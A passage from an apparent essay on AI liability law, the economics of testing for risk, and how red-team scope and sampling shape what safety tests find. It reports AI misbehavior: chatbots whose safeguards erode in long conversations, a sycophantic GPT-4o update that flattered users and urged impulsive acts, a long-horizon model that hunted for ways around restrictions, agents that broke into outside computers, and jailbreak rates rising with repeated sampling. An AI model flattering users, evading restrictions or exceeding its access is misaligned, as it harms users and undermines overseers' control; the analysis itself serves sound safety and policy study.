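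The dollar amounts in Viscusi's table are therefore poor predictions of what a real jury would award. The direction of the effect is more believable, because it matches what jurors said after real trials and how plaintiffs' lawyers use such documents. A general counsel who reads about the Malibu verdict may still give little weight to the base rate in Florida.

### When an AI company warns about its own products

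The heads of AI companies have announced their worries on stage, whereas car makers kept theirs in internal memos. VandeHei and Allen (2026) argued in *Behind the Curtain*, published in October by the news site Axios, that these public warnings will hurt the companies in court. Product liability depends on what was foreseeable and what the company knew, they wrote, and the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence of both. They called candor "good for safety but terrible for litigation" and expected company lawyers to push hard for less candor.

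A company's public warnings can also help its defense. Its lawyers will argue that it spoke about dangers often and took pains to protect users, so its frankness is a sign of care. The strength of that argument depends largely on which danger the company was frank about. An executive's remark that AI might end civilization proves very little about whether he knew that a chatbot's safeguards weakened after midnight, whereas a red-team finding of that weakness does prove it. The public warning is also easier to defend because everyone could hear it, while only the company may have known about the finding.

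If an AI system did something alarming, jurors may blame the company even with little documentary evidence. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy, who works for the firm Verdict Insight Partners, warns that jurors may treat even unexpected behavior by an AI system as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. Monroy advises companies on how to document their risk controls, which is the opposite of keeping fewer records.

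On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens largely with the defendants' own words. It quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI predicting in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The most recent quotation comes from two days before the suit, when Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that a catastrophic incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

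The groups want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They are not seeking damages for an injury. They rely on a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices, and the practices they call unlawful include building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. As of November 13, the day after the filing, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had responded.

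The plaintiffs allege that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. They cite public statements and news reports of AI agents that broke into outside computers that year, some of them during tests. No judge has yet decided whether those sources prove the allegation. If the case survives an early motion to dismiss, pre-trial discovery could let the plaintiffs compare the public warnings with internal test reports. Those reports would be far better evidence of what each company knew about a particular system.

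Anthropic's filing also shows why a company can't always stay quiet. A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about the main risks to its business, and leaving one out can lead to a different lawsuit.

### What the death suits say about testing

Plaintiffs in the chatbot death cases argue both that OpenAI knew of the danger and that it did not test enough to find out how serious the danger was. The best-known version of the second argument is in the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o, the model their son used, into one week so that it could launch the model before a rival Google product. No court appears to have ruled on whether the allegation is true.

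The family can use a rushed schedule to argue negligence, on the grounds that a reasonable company would have kept to its own plan. They can also seek punitive damages by arguing that the executives who shortened the plan understood what they were giving up. The original plan is powerful evidence because the company wrote it. A company that had never planned more than a week of testing would be harder to attack on this point, although its product would be no safer.

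In a later case, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, accusing it of negligence in the death of a 15-year-old and in harm to other users' mental health. In another October case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

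These are all one side's accusations, and a jury would see different test records for each. After years of lawsuits and news coverage, a company can hardly say that it never thought of suicide, so the dispute will be about how well it tested and what it did with the results. A narrower question is whether anyone at OpenAI tried asking how to taper an anti-seizure drug. If someone did and got a dangerous answer, the parents' lawyers will want that transcript more than any executive's speech. Without such a test, they will have to show that OpenAI should have run one.

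### Whether it is safer not to know

An executive may conclude from this that the company would be legally safer if the tester had stopped before finding the danger. The law counters that incentive in two ways, but both have gaps.

One is constructive knowledge, which the court applied to the asbestos makers in *Borel*. In the chatbot case, the family's expert would point to the complaints from earlier users who had talked all night. Anyone who read them would have known where to look for the fault. The company would then owe compensation much as if it had found it.

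Constructive knowledge is less useful for winning punitive damages. When a rule requires conscious disregard, the plaintiff has to prove what someone was actually aware of, and can't easily do that by showing what a better test would have revealed. A company that looked for a fault, found it and launched anyway is therefore in more legal danger than one that didn't look, even if both sold the same chatbot and it led to the same death.

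Willful blindness, which covers people who suspect the truth and arrange not to have it confirmed, narrows this gap. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute over a deep fryer, the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe that a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A Hong Kong company had copied a rival's fryer and then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. He found no problem, but the Court held that a jury could treat the company as having known about the patent.

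A company whose engineers suspect that safeguards fail in long conversations could hire outside red teamers, limit them to twenty messages and say nothing about the suspicion. It would get a clean report much like the fryer lawyer's letter. *Global-Tech* was a patent case, and state courts hearing injury claims may apply different legal standards, but a jury that saw the engineers' messages could easily find conscious disregard. A company that chose the same limit to save money, with no suspicion of a fault, would have run a poor test but would not be willfully blind.

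The General Motors ignition switch case shows the harm that avoidance can do. In 2014 the company recalled cars with faulty switches after documenting 13 deaths, and it paid a $35 million fine for failing to report the defect. It had told its staff to avoid words such as "defect". Its investigators described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to an action that nobody intended to take. Viscusi found no sign that the company had ever weighed the switch's risks against the cost of a repair. He suspects that the earlier verdicts had discouraged it from doing so, though he concedes that he can't prove the connection.

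Such an analysis would have favored a recall. Thirteen deaths at $9.1 million each come to $118 million, more than the recall's estimated cost of $100 million. By January 2015, the administrator of the victims' fund had accepted 50 death claims. The company's silence had mainly delayed the repair, since the lawsuits and the recall happened anyway.

An AI company can delay in the same way, but probably for less time. A popular chatbot has millions of users, and some of them will complain, publish what happened or sue. Once they do, the company has actual knowledge, whether or not it tested. If it then ignored the complaints and did not study the problem further, it could face punitive damages.

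Ignorance protects a company best when the fault is hard to find. If a failure appears only after a skilled tester has spent weeks on it with special access to the model, a court is unlikely to find that reasonable inquiry would have revealed it, and nobody at the company suspects enough to be willfully blind. If a tester reported the same failure, the company would have actual knowledge of it. A company that thinks only about lawsuits therefore has good reason to test for the obvious dangers, which courts will assume it knew about, but much less reason to pay for a long, open-ended search that might find something worse.

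## When it pays a company to learn about its own risks

Economists treat knowledge of a danger as something a company buys if it expects to gain more than the test costs. The gain depends on whether the company is allowed to keep a bad result secret and on who pays when somebody gets hurt.

### Why allowing silence can lead to more testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies whose products may harm their own customers. At first, a company knows only how much harm products like its own tend to cause. It can pay a cost *k*, which differs between companies, to learn *h*, the harm to expect from its own product. Customers can't see *h* and can't tell whether the company has looked. A company that knows *h* can prove it, for instance by asking a reputable outside body to confirm the test results. In the basic version of the model,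 nobody can sue.

Suppose first that a company must publish whatever it learns. Write *π*(*h*) for its profit when everyone knows the harm is *h*, and *E* for an average over the possible levels of harm. Learning *h* is then worth

*E*(*π*(*h*)) − *π*(*E*(*h*)).

The company's gain from testing is the average profit it would make if it learned and published the true harm, minus the profit it would make if everyone assumed average harm. The company pays for the test if this gain is at least *k*, the cost of the test. The gain is always positive, because a company that knows the harm can set its price accordingly.

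Polinsky and Shavell give a numerical example in which a product costs nothing to make. One customer in ten values it at 7 and the rest value it at 5. The harm is 4 with a probability of one quarter and 6 with a probability of three quarters, which averages 5.5. If the company doesn't test, only the customers who value the product at 7 buy it. They pay 1.5, and the company makes 0.15 per potential customer. If it publishes a harm of 4, everyone will pay 1 and it makes 1. If it publishes a harm of 6, only the customers who value the product at 7 will pay 1, and it makes 0.1. The average profit with a test is 0.325, so the test is worth 0.325 − 0.15 = 0.175. Half the companies can test for 0.2 and the others for 1, so none of them tests.

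If companies may keep quiet, those that find a harm of 4 publish it and those that find 6 say nothing. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers can't tell the companies that found 6 from those that never ran a test, so they assume a harm of about 5.71 for every silent company. A company that found 6 therefore does better by staying silent. In an earlier model by Grossman, sellers can't hide bad quality this way because every seller knows the quality of its own goods. The best of the silent sellers gains by speaking up, then the next best does, and so on until everyone has spoken.

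Letting companies keep bad results to themselves makes the test more valuable in two ways. A company with a bad result makes 0.129 instead of 0.1. A company that never tested also makes 0.129, down from 0.15, because customers now suspect it of hiding a bad result. The value of the test rises to about 0.218, so companies whose test costs 0.2 run it.

Society gains too in this case. Welfare, which is customers' benefits minus harm and costs, is higher when companies may stay silent (0.163) than when they must publish (0.150), because some customers learn about safe products they would otherwise have passed up. But if the chance of the lower harm is 80 percent instead of 25 percent, the companies with cheap tests run them under either rule. Forcing them to publish then improves customers' choices without reducing testing, and raises welfare from 0.70 to 0.79. Polinsky and Shavell could not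 find a simple condition that separates the two cases.

A disclosure rule can therefore leave companies with less to disclose, but the argument applies only partly to red teaming. In the model, what companies learn about their risks affects prices and purchases. They never use it to repair anything, and repair is the main reason to look for danger. The model also assumes that the state can find out which companies know their risks. Polinsky and Shavell defend this assumption by pointing to subpoenas and testimony under oath.

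### What changes when victims can sue

The results also hold under a negligence rule. A company that takes due care owes nothing for the harm that remains, so its customers bear that harm and want to know how large it is. A company with bad news therefore still gains by not disclosing it.

Under strict liability, the company compensates everyone its product hurts. Customers then have no reason to care about *h*, so requiring the company to publish it makes no difference. The company still wants to know *h* because it now pays for the harm, and it will raise its price if the harm is worse than expected. This part of the theory works better for broken water heaters than for suicides, since no payment makes up for a death.

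In other models, companies use what they learn to choose their precautions. Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) showed that strict liability leads them to investigate as much as society would want and then take the right amount of care. Under negligence, the outcome depends on how courts treat a company that didn't investigate. Kaplow and Shavell argued in the same year that negligence can cause too much investigation, because a company that learns what due care requires can meet the standard and leave victims to bear the remaining harm.

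Both results assume that companies have no insurance. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) adds insurance and owners who dislike risk. Suppose that a fully insured company will spend $7 million on premiums and precautions if it doesn't know how dangerous its product is. If it investigates, it is equally likely to find that the product is safe and spend $2 million, or that it is dangerous and spend $10 million. Investigating lowers the average spending to $6 million but makes the amount uncertain beforehand, which Bajtelsmit and Thistle call classification risk. They find that a cautious owner may therefore prefer not to know, even under strict liability and even if the information is free.

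They also compared four versions of negligence, shown here with insurance available.

| How the court judges a company that did not investigate | The company's reason to investigate |
|---|---|
| It is negligent for not investigating, however careful it was otherwise | Stronger than under strict liability, though ignorance can still pay |
| It should have taken the precautions of a fully informed company | Ignorance can pay |
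| It should have taken those precautions, but only if investigating was worthwhile for society | Investigating never leaves it worse off |
| It should have taken the precautions that made sense given what it actually knew | Ignorance can pay, even without insurance |

American law mixes these approaches. The duty to test in *Borel* comes close to the top row, and constructive knowledge resembles the second. Punitive damages for conscious disregard depend on what the company actually knew, as in the bottom row. There, a company that learns of a danger has to do more about it.

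Insurers could restore the incentive to investigate under strict liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe a policy that charges every company the same premium. If a company discovers that its product is dangerous and takes precautions, the insurer refunds their extra cost. The insurer must be able to see which companies investigated and whether they then took precautions. The theory also assumes that tests are always right and courts never make mistakes. Classification risk probably matters more to a small company whose owner has everything invested in it than to a large AI developer with many shareholders.

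### A choice of three tests

Courts sometimes give a shallow test too much credit, and this mistake matters a great deal to red teaming, as the invented example below shows.

A company is about to launch an AI product that has a 20 percent chance of containing a serious flaw. The flaw would cause $100 million of harm and cost $30 million to fix. A full test costs $2 million and always finds the flaw if it exists. A narrow test costs $0.5 million and finds it one time in ten. The company fixes whatever it finds. If the flaw causes harm, a court holds the company liable half the time if it ran no test, but only one time in ten if it ran the narrow test, because the test looks like due care.

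| Expected cost, $ millions | No test | Narrow test | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Repair | 0 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 30 = 0.6 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 |
| Harm to victims | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = 18 | 0 |
| Damages the company pays | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 | 0 |
| **Company's total** (test, repair, damages) | **10** | **2.9** | **8** |
| **Society's total** (test, repair, harm) | **20** | **19.1** | **8** |

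The company picks the narrow test, which leaves society almost as badly off as no test. If the narrow test didn't exist, the company would choose the full test, because that would cost it $8 million, compared with $10 million for no test. So the threat of a negligence suit pushes the company toward a thorough search, but only when a cheaper test wouldn't protect it from the suit.

The narrow test appeals to the company almost entirely because courts are less likely to hold a company liable if it has run one. If courts held narrowly tested companies liable half the time, like untested ones, choosing the narrow test would cost the company $10.1 million in total, slightly more than doing nothing. The test itself costs $0.5 million, and the legal credit for running it is worth $7.2 million.

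Courts can change the company's decision even if they miss some narrow tests. If they hold a company that tested narrowly liable with probability *q*, its expected total cost is 1.1 + 18*q* million dollars, which exceeds $8 million once *q* is above about 38 percent. A court that applied Learned Hand's formula with all the facts would hold the company liable every time, since the full test would have prevented far more harm than it cost. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm however well it tested, so its costs match society's and it runs the full test.

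In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) explains that courts are likely to make mistakes here because they have to decide whether an investigation had a good enough chance of success at the time to be worth its cost. A company may avoid a line of inquiry because it expects that no court will ever hear of it, and Shavell notes the "perversity" that starting to look could create the evidence that there was something to find. Fear of judicial error can also lead to more testing than society needs, and some of the extra testing will be whatever is easiest to prove. Shavell describes a doctor who has listened carefully to a patient's heart but also orders an unnecessary electrocardiogram, because it leaves a printout and a court might not believe that he listened.

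### Where the models fit AI badly

The victims in Polinsky and Shavell's analysis are customers, but someone whose bank account is emptied by a criminal using an AI system may never have used the product. Buyers have much less reason to pay extra for a product that is safer for strangers than for one that is safer for themselves, though some business customers care about harm to strangers, if only because the strangers might sue them too. If the harm affects neither what customers will pay nor what the company owes, *π*(*h*) is the same for every *h*, so the value of learning *h* is zero. One argument for liability in an essay for the Institute for Law & AI is that markets fail to deal with harm to third parties.

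Strict liability also gives much weaker incentives when the damages exceed what the company can pay. Suppose the company in the example has only $35 million to lose. Without a test it expects to pay 0.2 × 35 = $7 million, which is less than the $8 million cost of the full test and repairs, so it launches untested. It would need to have at least $40 million at stake for the full test to be worth the cost. The largest AI developers could easily pay $100 million, but they couldn't pay for every harm they warn about.

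Shavell points out that large companies have this problem too, and that it most affects precautions against extreme losses. His example is an extra concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which would matter only in an accident that would bankrupt the owner anyway. Red teaming a model to see whether it would help someone make biological weapons is a similar precaution. Shavell considers several remedies, including minimum assets, rules on liability insurance, direct regulation and criminal penalties, but each has limits. A minimum asset rule can keep out small companies that would do little harm, and a regulator has to know which precautions to require. Insurance may not be enough if Anthropic is right that a catastrophe could exceed what the whole industry can cover.

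Some flaws have no known fix. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that techniques for getting past AI safeguards still exist despite long research into stopping them. If the flaw in the example couldn't be fixed and cancelling the launch would cost $120 million in lost profit, a strictly liable company that found the flaw would launch anyway and pay the $100 million. The company wouldn't buy the test, because the result wouldn't change its decision. Under negligence, the finding could even hurt the company by helping the victims' lawyers. Testing becomes valuable again if the company has a cheaper response, such as removing a risky feature or releasing the product to fewer people.

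Strict liability can still reduce harm from a flaw like this by making the product more expensive. In one of Shavell's examples, a product costs 12 to make carefully and causes an expected harm of 3 to strangers. Under negligence it sells for 12, and a customer who values it at 13 buys it even though it costs society 15. Under strict liability the price rises to 15, so he doesn't buy it. Courts applying negligence rarely ask whether a company should have sold less of a product or not launched it.

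The risk of losing business can partly replace liability as a reason to test thoroughly. If the flaw caused harm and the bad publicity cost the company another $40 million, whatever a court decided, the narrow test would cost it $10.1 million in all and the full test would be cheaper. About $28 million of lost business would be enough. But this works only if people trace the harm to the product, and customers can seldom judge safety in advance. Shavell writes that no company will pay for extra safety if customers can't recognize it and pay more for it.

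The models also treat a company as a single person who wants profit, while many people who test AI systems want to find the danger for its own sake. They may work late on a problem nobody assigned to them, which lowers *k* in Polinsky and Shavell's terms. In the three-way example, the company would still avoid the full test even if staff ran it for free, because it would expect to spend $6 million on repairs, more than twice the total cost of the narrow test. The repairs deter the company more than the price of the test does, so curious staff also need an executive willing to pay to fix what they find.

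### Strict liability for AI harm

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil notes that people who blast rock with dynamite or keep pet tigers are already strictly liable, because the law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous. He argues that the law should treat developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, in much the same way. The analogy fits one part of the legal test that Shavell quotes, which is that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

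The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models. According to the institute's summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026), it would also void contracts that force other companies to cover a developer's losses and leave negligence and other existing claims in place. The institute expects developers to respond by making models safe before release.

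Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) collects other arguments for strict liability. Developers are usually the party that can avoid harm most cheaply, and a simpler rule makes outcomes more predictable and reduces litigation. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts usually examine how a person and an AI system divided the planning, but it concedes that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of that interaction is unavailable. For red teaming, the best argument for strict liability is that courts would no longer have to judge the quality of the testing. A company would save money if a long search found a flaw it could fix, but not by accumulating records of passed tests.

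Opponents reply that a developer would pay for all the harm and collect only part of the benefit. If a medical chatbot saves many lives but causes a few deaths, its maker might have to withdraw it, because the people it saved won't pay the maker for the full benefit. The developer may also be the wrong party to hold liable. *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, in The Regulatory Review, objects to a US Senate bill that would hold AI providers responsible when users break securities law, unless the providers took reasonable preventive steps. It argues that the party able to avoid the harm at the lowest cost should pay, the same principle that Trout's sources use to support developer liability. A bank trader who uses a chatbot for fraud could avoid the harm by not committing fraud. Users may also take less care if they know that someone will compensate them,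 so economists usually pair strict liability with a defense for cases where the victim was careless.

Some proposals would instead reduce developers' liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who obtain private certification be protected from suits over customer misuse. OpenAI has backed an Illinois bill that would limit liability for the largest harms, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

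The argument for strict liability seems strongest when a product seriously harms outsiders and the developer can afford to compensate them. Outsiders can't influence the product through the market, and the developer has enough to lose that liability can change its behavior. Strict liability needs support from insurance or regulation if a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer. The argument is weaker when the harm depends mainly on what the user chose to do.

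Strict product liability may also leave courts judging how well a company tested its product. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) asks states to establish that AI models are products, so that existing product liability law applies to them. But under that law, as Shavell explains, American courts use a form of negligence for claims of bad design and failure to warn. They ask whether the company could have chosen a safer design or given a warning at reasonable cost. A fault in a chatbot's training affects every copy, so the dispute would probably be about design, and a record of red teaming would matter much as it does now.

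A company might still get some legal benefit from not knowing about a risk, even if its activity is abnormally dangerous. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) argues that foreseeability is central even to strict liability, because the law imposes strict liability on people who create a danger they can control, and nobody can control a danger they can't recognize. A developer could then argue that a failure was too strange for anyone to have predicted. That argument would be harder to make if a tester had produced the same failure beforehand.

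## How the scope of an AI test is set and what it leaves out

The scope of a test sets what testers may examine, what access they get, how long they have, and what counts as a failure. In the cost example above, a company saved money with a narrow test because courts usually accepted it as due care. Real companies usually set the scope through a series of smaller decisions, often in different meetings, rather than by choosing between a ready-made narrow test and a full one. Each decision affects what the testers can find.

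| Choice | Favors a clean record | Favors finding the worst failure | Innocent reason for the narrow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms listed | Harms with a published benchmark, tested one at a time | An open question: how could this product badly hurt someone? | Nobody can test for everything, and known harms are often the likeliest |
| Model version | An earlier version that did well | The version going on sale, with every feature on, and again after each update | The final version may be ready only days before launch |
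| Access | The customer's screen | Also a version without safeguards, and the model's internal workings | Outsiders could leak the model, and a version without safeguards is dangerous |
| Tester skill | Generalists with a script | Specialists in the harm, and people who have broken similar systems | Such people are scarce and expensive |
| Time and computing budget | Short trials, each run once | Long trials, each repeated many times | Cost, and competitors' launch dates |
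| Pass mark | Launch unless testers prove a danger | Launch only if testers can rule the danger out | Nobody can rule out every danger, so a strict mark could block every product |
| Stopping rule | Stop on a fixed date | Stop when new ideas no longer produce new kinds of failure | Staff and customers need a date to plan around |
| Duty to act | Managers receive the report for information | A named executive must answer each serious finding before launch | Testers can be wrong, and someone has to weigh the product's benefits |

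An outsider can't infer much from one narrow choice about a test's scope. Eight narrow choices would look more deliberate, though a company in a hurry could end up with the same plan without consulting a lawyer. The choices also affect one another. For example, even months of testing an earlier version can't reveal a fault in a feature engineers added last week.

The list of harms is the easiest choice to check, because companies publish it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on answers to users under 18, mental-health conversations with simulated users, attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards over several messages, and deception in coding work, among many others. Such a list may be long partly so that the company has a record of what it tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card for a later model and skipped many items that, he remarked,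 have to be there "in case something goes wrong" but look just as a reader would expect.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers hold *n* conversations with a chatbot, picked at random from the kinds its customers will have, and see no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find how high *p* could plausibly be, statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

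(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for a small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The answer is therefore roughly

*p* = 3/*n*.

If 1,000 test conversations produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 percent. For a product with ten million conversations a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures daily.

In the invented case, a tester acted out ten all-night conversations, and the chatbot failed in three. If one customer conversation in 3,000 lasts all night and the chatbot fails in those at the same rate, it fails in one conversation in 10,000. A test of 1,000 random conversations would miss the fault about 90 percent of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), yet at ten million conversations a day, the fault would occur 1,000 times a day. Testers would need about 30,000 random conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at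 least once.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that whoever scores them can recognize a failure. A fixed set of benchmark questions isn't a random sample of what customers will type. If every trial is a single message, even a million trials without a failure would leave the failure rate in all-night conversations unknown. A jury may be impressed by "a thousand tests and no failures" unless the family's expert explains the arithmetic.

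### Searching instead of sampling

Red teamers usually choose their conversations deliberately rather than at random. If the fault appears in 30 percent of all-night conversations, a tester who acts out ten of them has a 97 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰). She needs so few because she has read the complaints and knows to test all-night conversations.

The company can't work out from her result how many customers are at risk, because that also depends on how many of them talk all night. If she had found nothing, the company could not have applied the 3/*n* rule, because she chose the conversations herself. The value of a search that finds nothing depends on how good the searchers are. A company could test their skill by planting a known fault in a copy of the product and seeing whether they find it.

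Searching for failures matters most when the user is malicious. A criminal keeps trying until something works and may then tell others how he did it, so a failure that would turn up once in a billion ordinary conversations can become common soon after launch.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which proposes a model for public red teaming, says the practice mainly aims to give a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", meaning all the ways it can cause harm, but acknowledges that AI red teaming "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". Without one, a company can list the harms it tested for but can't say how much of the harm surface they cover.

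### How results change with effort

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a safety result depends on the number of tries. They gave five small, openly available models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The developers had trained all five models to refuse, and the researchers did not disguise the requests.

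Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of requests when researchers collected one answer to each. When they collected 10,000 answers to each, it answered 74 percent of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. The number of tries could also change how the models ranked. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few tries per request, but less safe after 1,000.

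An automated judge scored the answers, and over so many tries its mistakes add up. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would appear to produce at least one harmful answer. The judge must have been more reliable than that with Olmo-3-7B, because the total for that model was only 17.9 percent. The exact figures for the other models are less certain than the direction of the change.

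Collecting more than three million answers from each model is slow, so Angell and colleagues developed a method that needs fewer. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration. If the copy is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. They could estimate a failure rate of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The alteration requires access to the model's internal workings, so an outside tester with only a customer's access can't use the method.

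In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to predict the failures that a small test would miss. They measured the probability of a bad answer to each test query, looked at how fast it rose among the worst queries, and extended that trend to a much larger number of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that people will send the same kinds of query after launch as the testers did. It doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each failed attempt.

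A company can make its tests more realistic by drawing them from actual use. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. The model produced roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as an earlier model, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The sample is large and realistic, but it covers only coding work at one company, so it doesn't test how the model talks to a lonely teenager.

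Cheaper methods of finding rare failures could also raise the legal standard of care, because they lower the burden of precaution in Learned Hand's formula. A plaintiff's lawyer might compare a company that ignored these methods to the tug owners who didn't equip their boats with radios.

### Less time to test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some had less than a week and quotes a tester who thought the company should have become more cautious as its models improved.

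The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* covers two further complaints from the same reporting. OpenAI had promised to check for dangerous misuse by giving models extra training on specialist data, but had reportedly done so only with older, less capable ones. It also tested "checkpoints", versions of a model that engineers are still working on. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

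The testers and OpenAI could both be right. A computer can run more trials in an afternoon than people can in months, and random sampling depends on the number of trials. But automation is less help to an expert who has noticed something odd and needs to work out why it happens. The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI's Safety Gamble* says insiders pointed to dangers in GPT-4 that took two months to discover. If that is accurate, a week of testing might have missed them.

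A single trial can also be too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it, and once found one after an hour. OpenAI's existing tests had missed the problem, which came to light when staff used the model for their own work. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and restored limited use with closer monitoring.

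### Who does the testing

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes between testing by a company's own staff, by contractors and by independent outsiders. It argues that outsiders can test more because there are many more of them, and that they bring knowledge the staff lack and have no conflict of interest. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) makes a similar case for outside expertise. For example, outside scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models could develop procedures for biological experiments.

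Companies don't always specify what they expect from outside testers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 10 percent for its use of third parties to check its safeguards. The company had promised rigorous testing by its own security teams, "supplemented by external experts". It had not described the process, the methods or the expertise it required, so it could keep that promise with very little outside testing.

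These are good reasons to expect outsiders to find things that staff miss, but they don't show how often it happens. A fair comparison would give both groups the same model, access and number of hours. If a contract gives outsiders a week with the interface customers use, a short list of findings may be due more to those limits than to the product's safety. The contract may also determine whether they can publish what they find.

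### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how the update had passed its review. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, didn't identify sycophancy, but some reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

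OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions, even though the measurements were positive. It released the update and later wrote that this was "the wrong call". Two days after the release, early use showed clearly that something was wrong, and on the Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

Several choices of scope contributed to the mistake. Flattery was not on the list of harms to test for. The trial with users measured whether they liked the answers, which is a poor way to detect flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stating false things) more to track progress than to decide whether to launch. OpenAI's account suggests ordinary causes, such as a failure to recognize how many people came to ChatGPT for deeply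 personal advice.

The company promised to treat problems of behavior and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it can't measure them precisely and users like the product. This promise gives future testers more authority. It also gives plaintiffs' lawyers a public commitment to compare with later launches, which would be more useful to them than the testers' vague remark.

### Pass marks that stopped work

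In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under a standard like this, the company has to act when it can't exclude a danger, even without proof. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

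A pause like this can be an innocent reason for temporarily doing less testing, because a model that may be able to break into computers is dangerous to work with until the laboratory is secure. OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it, according to OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra.

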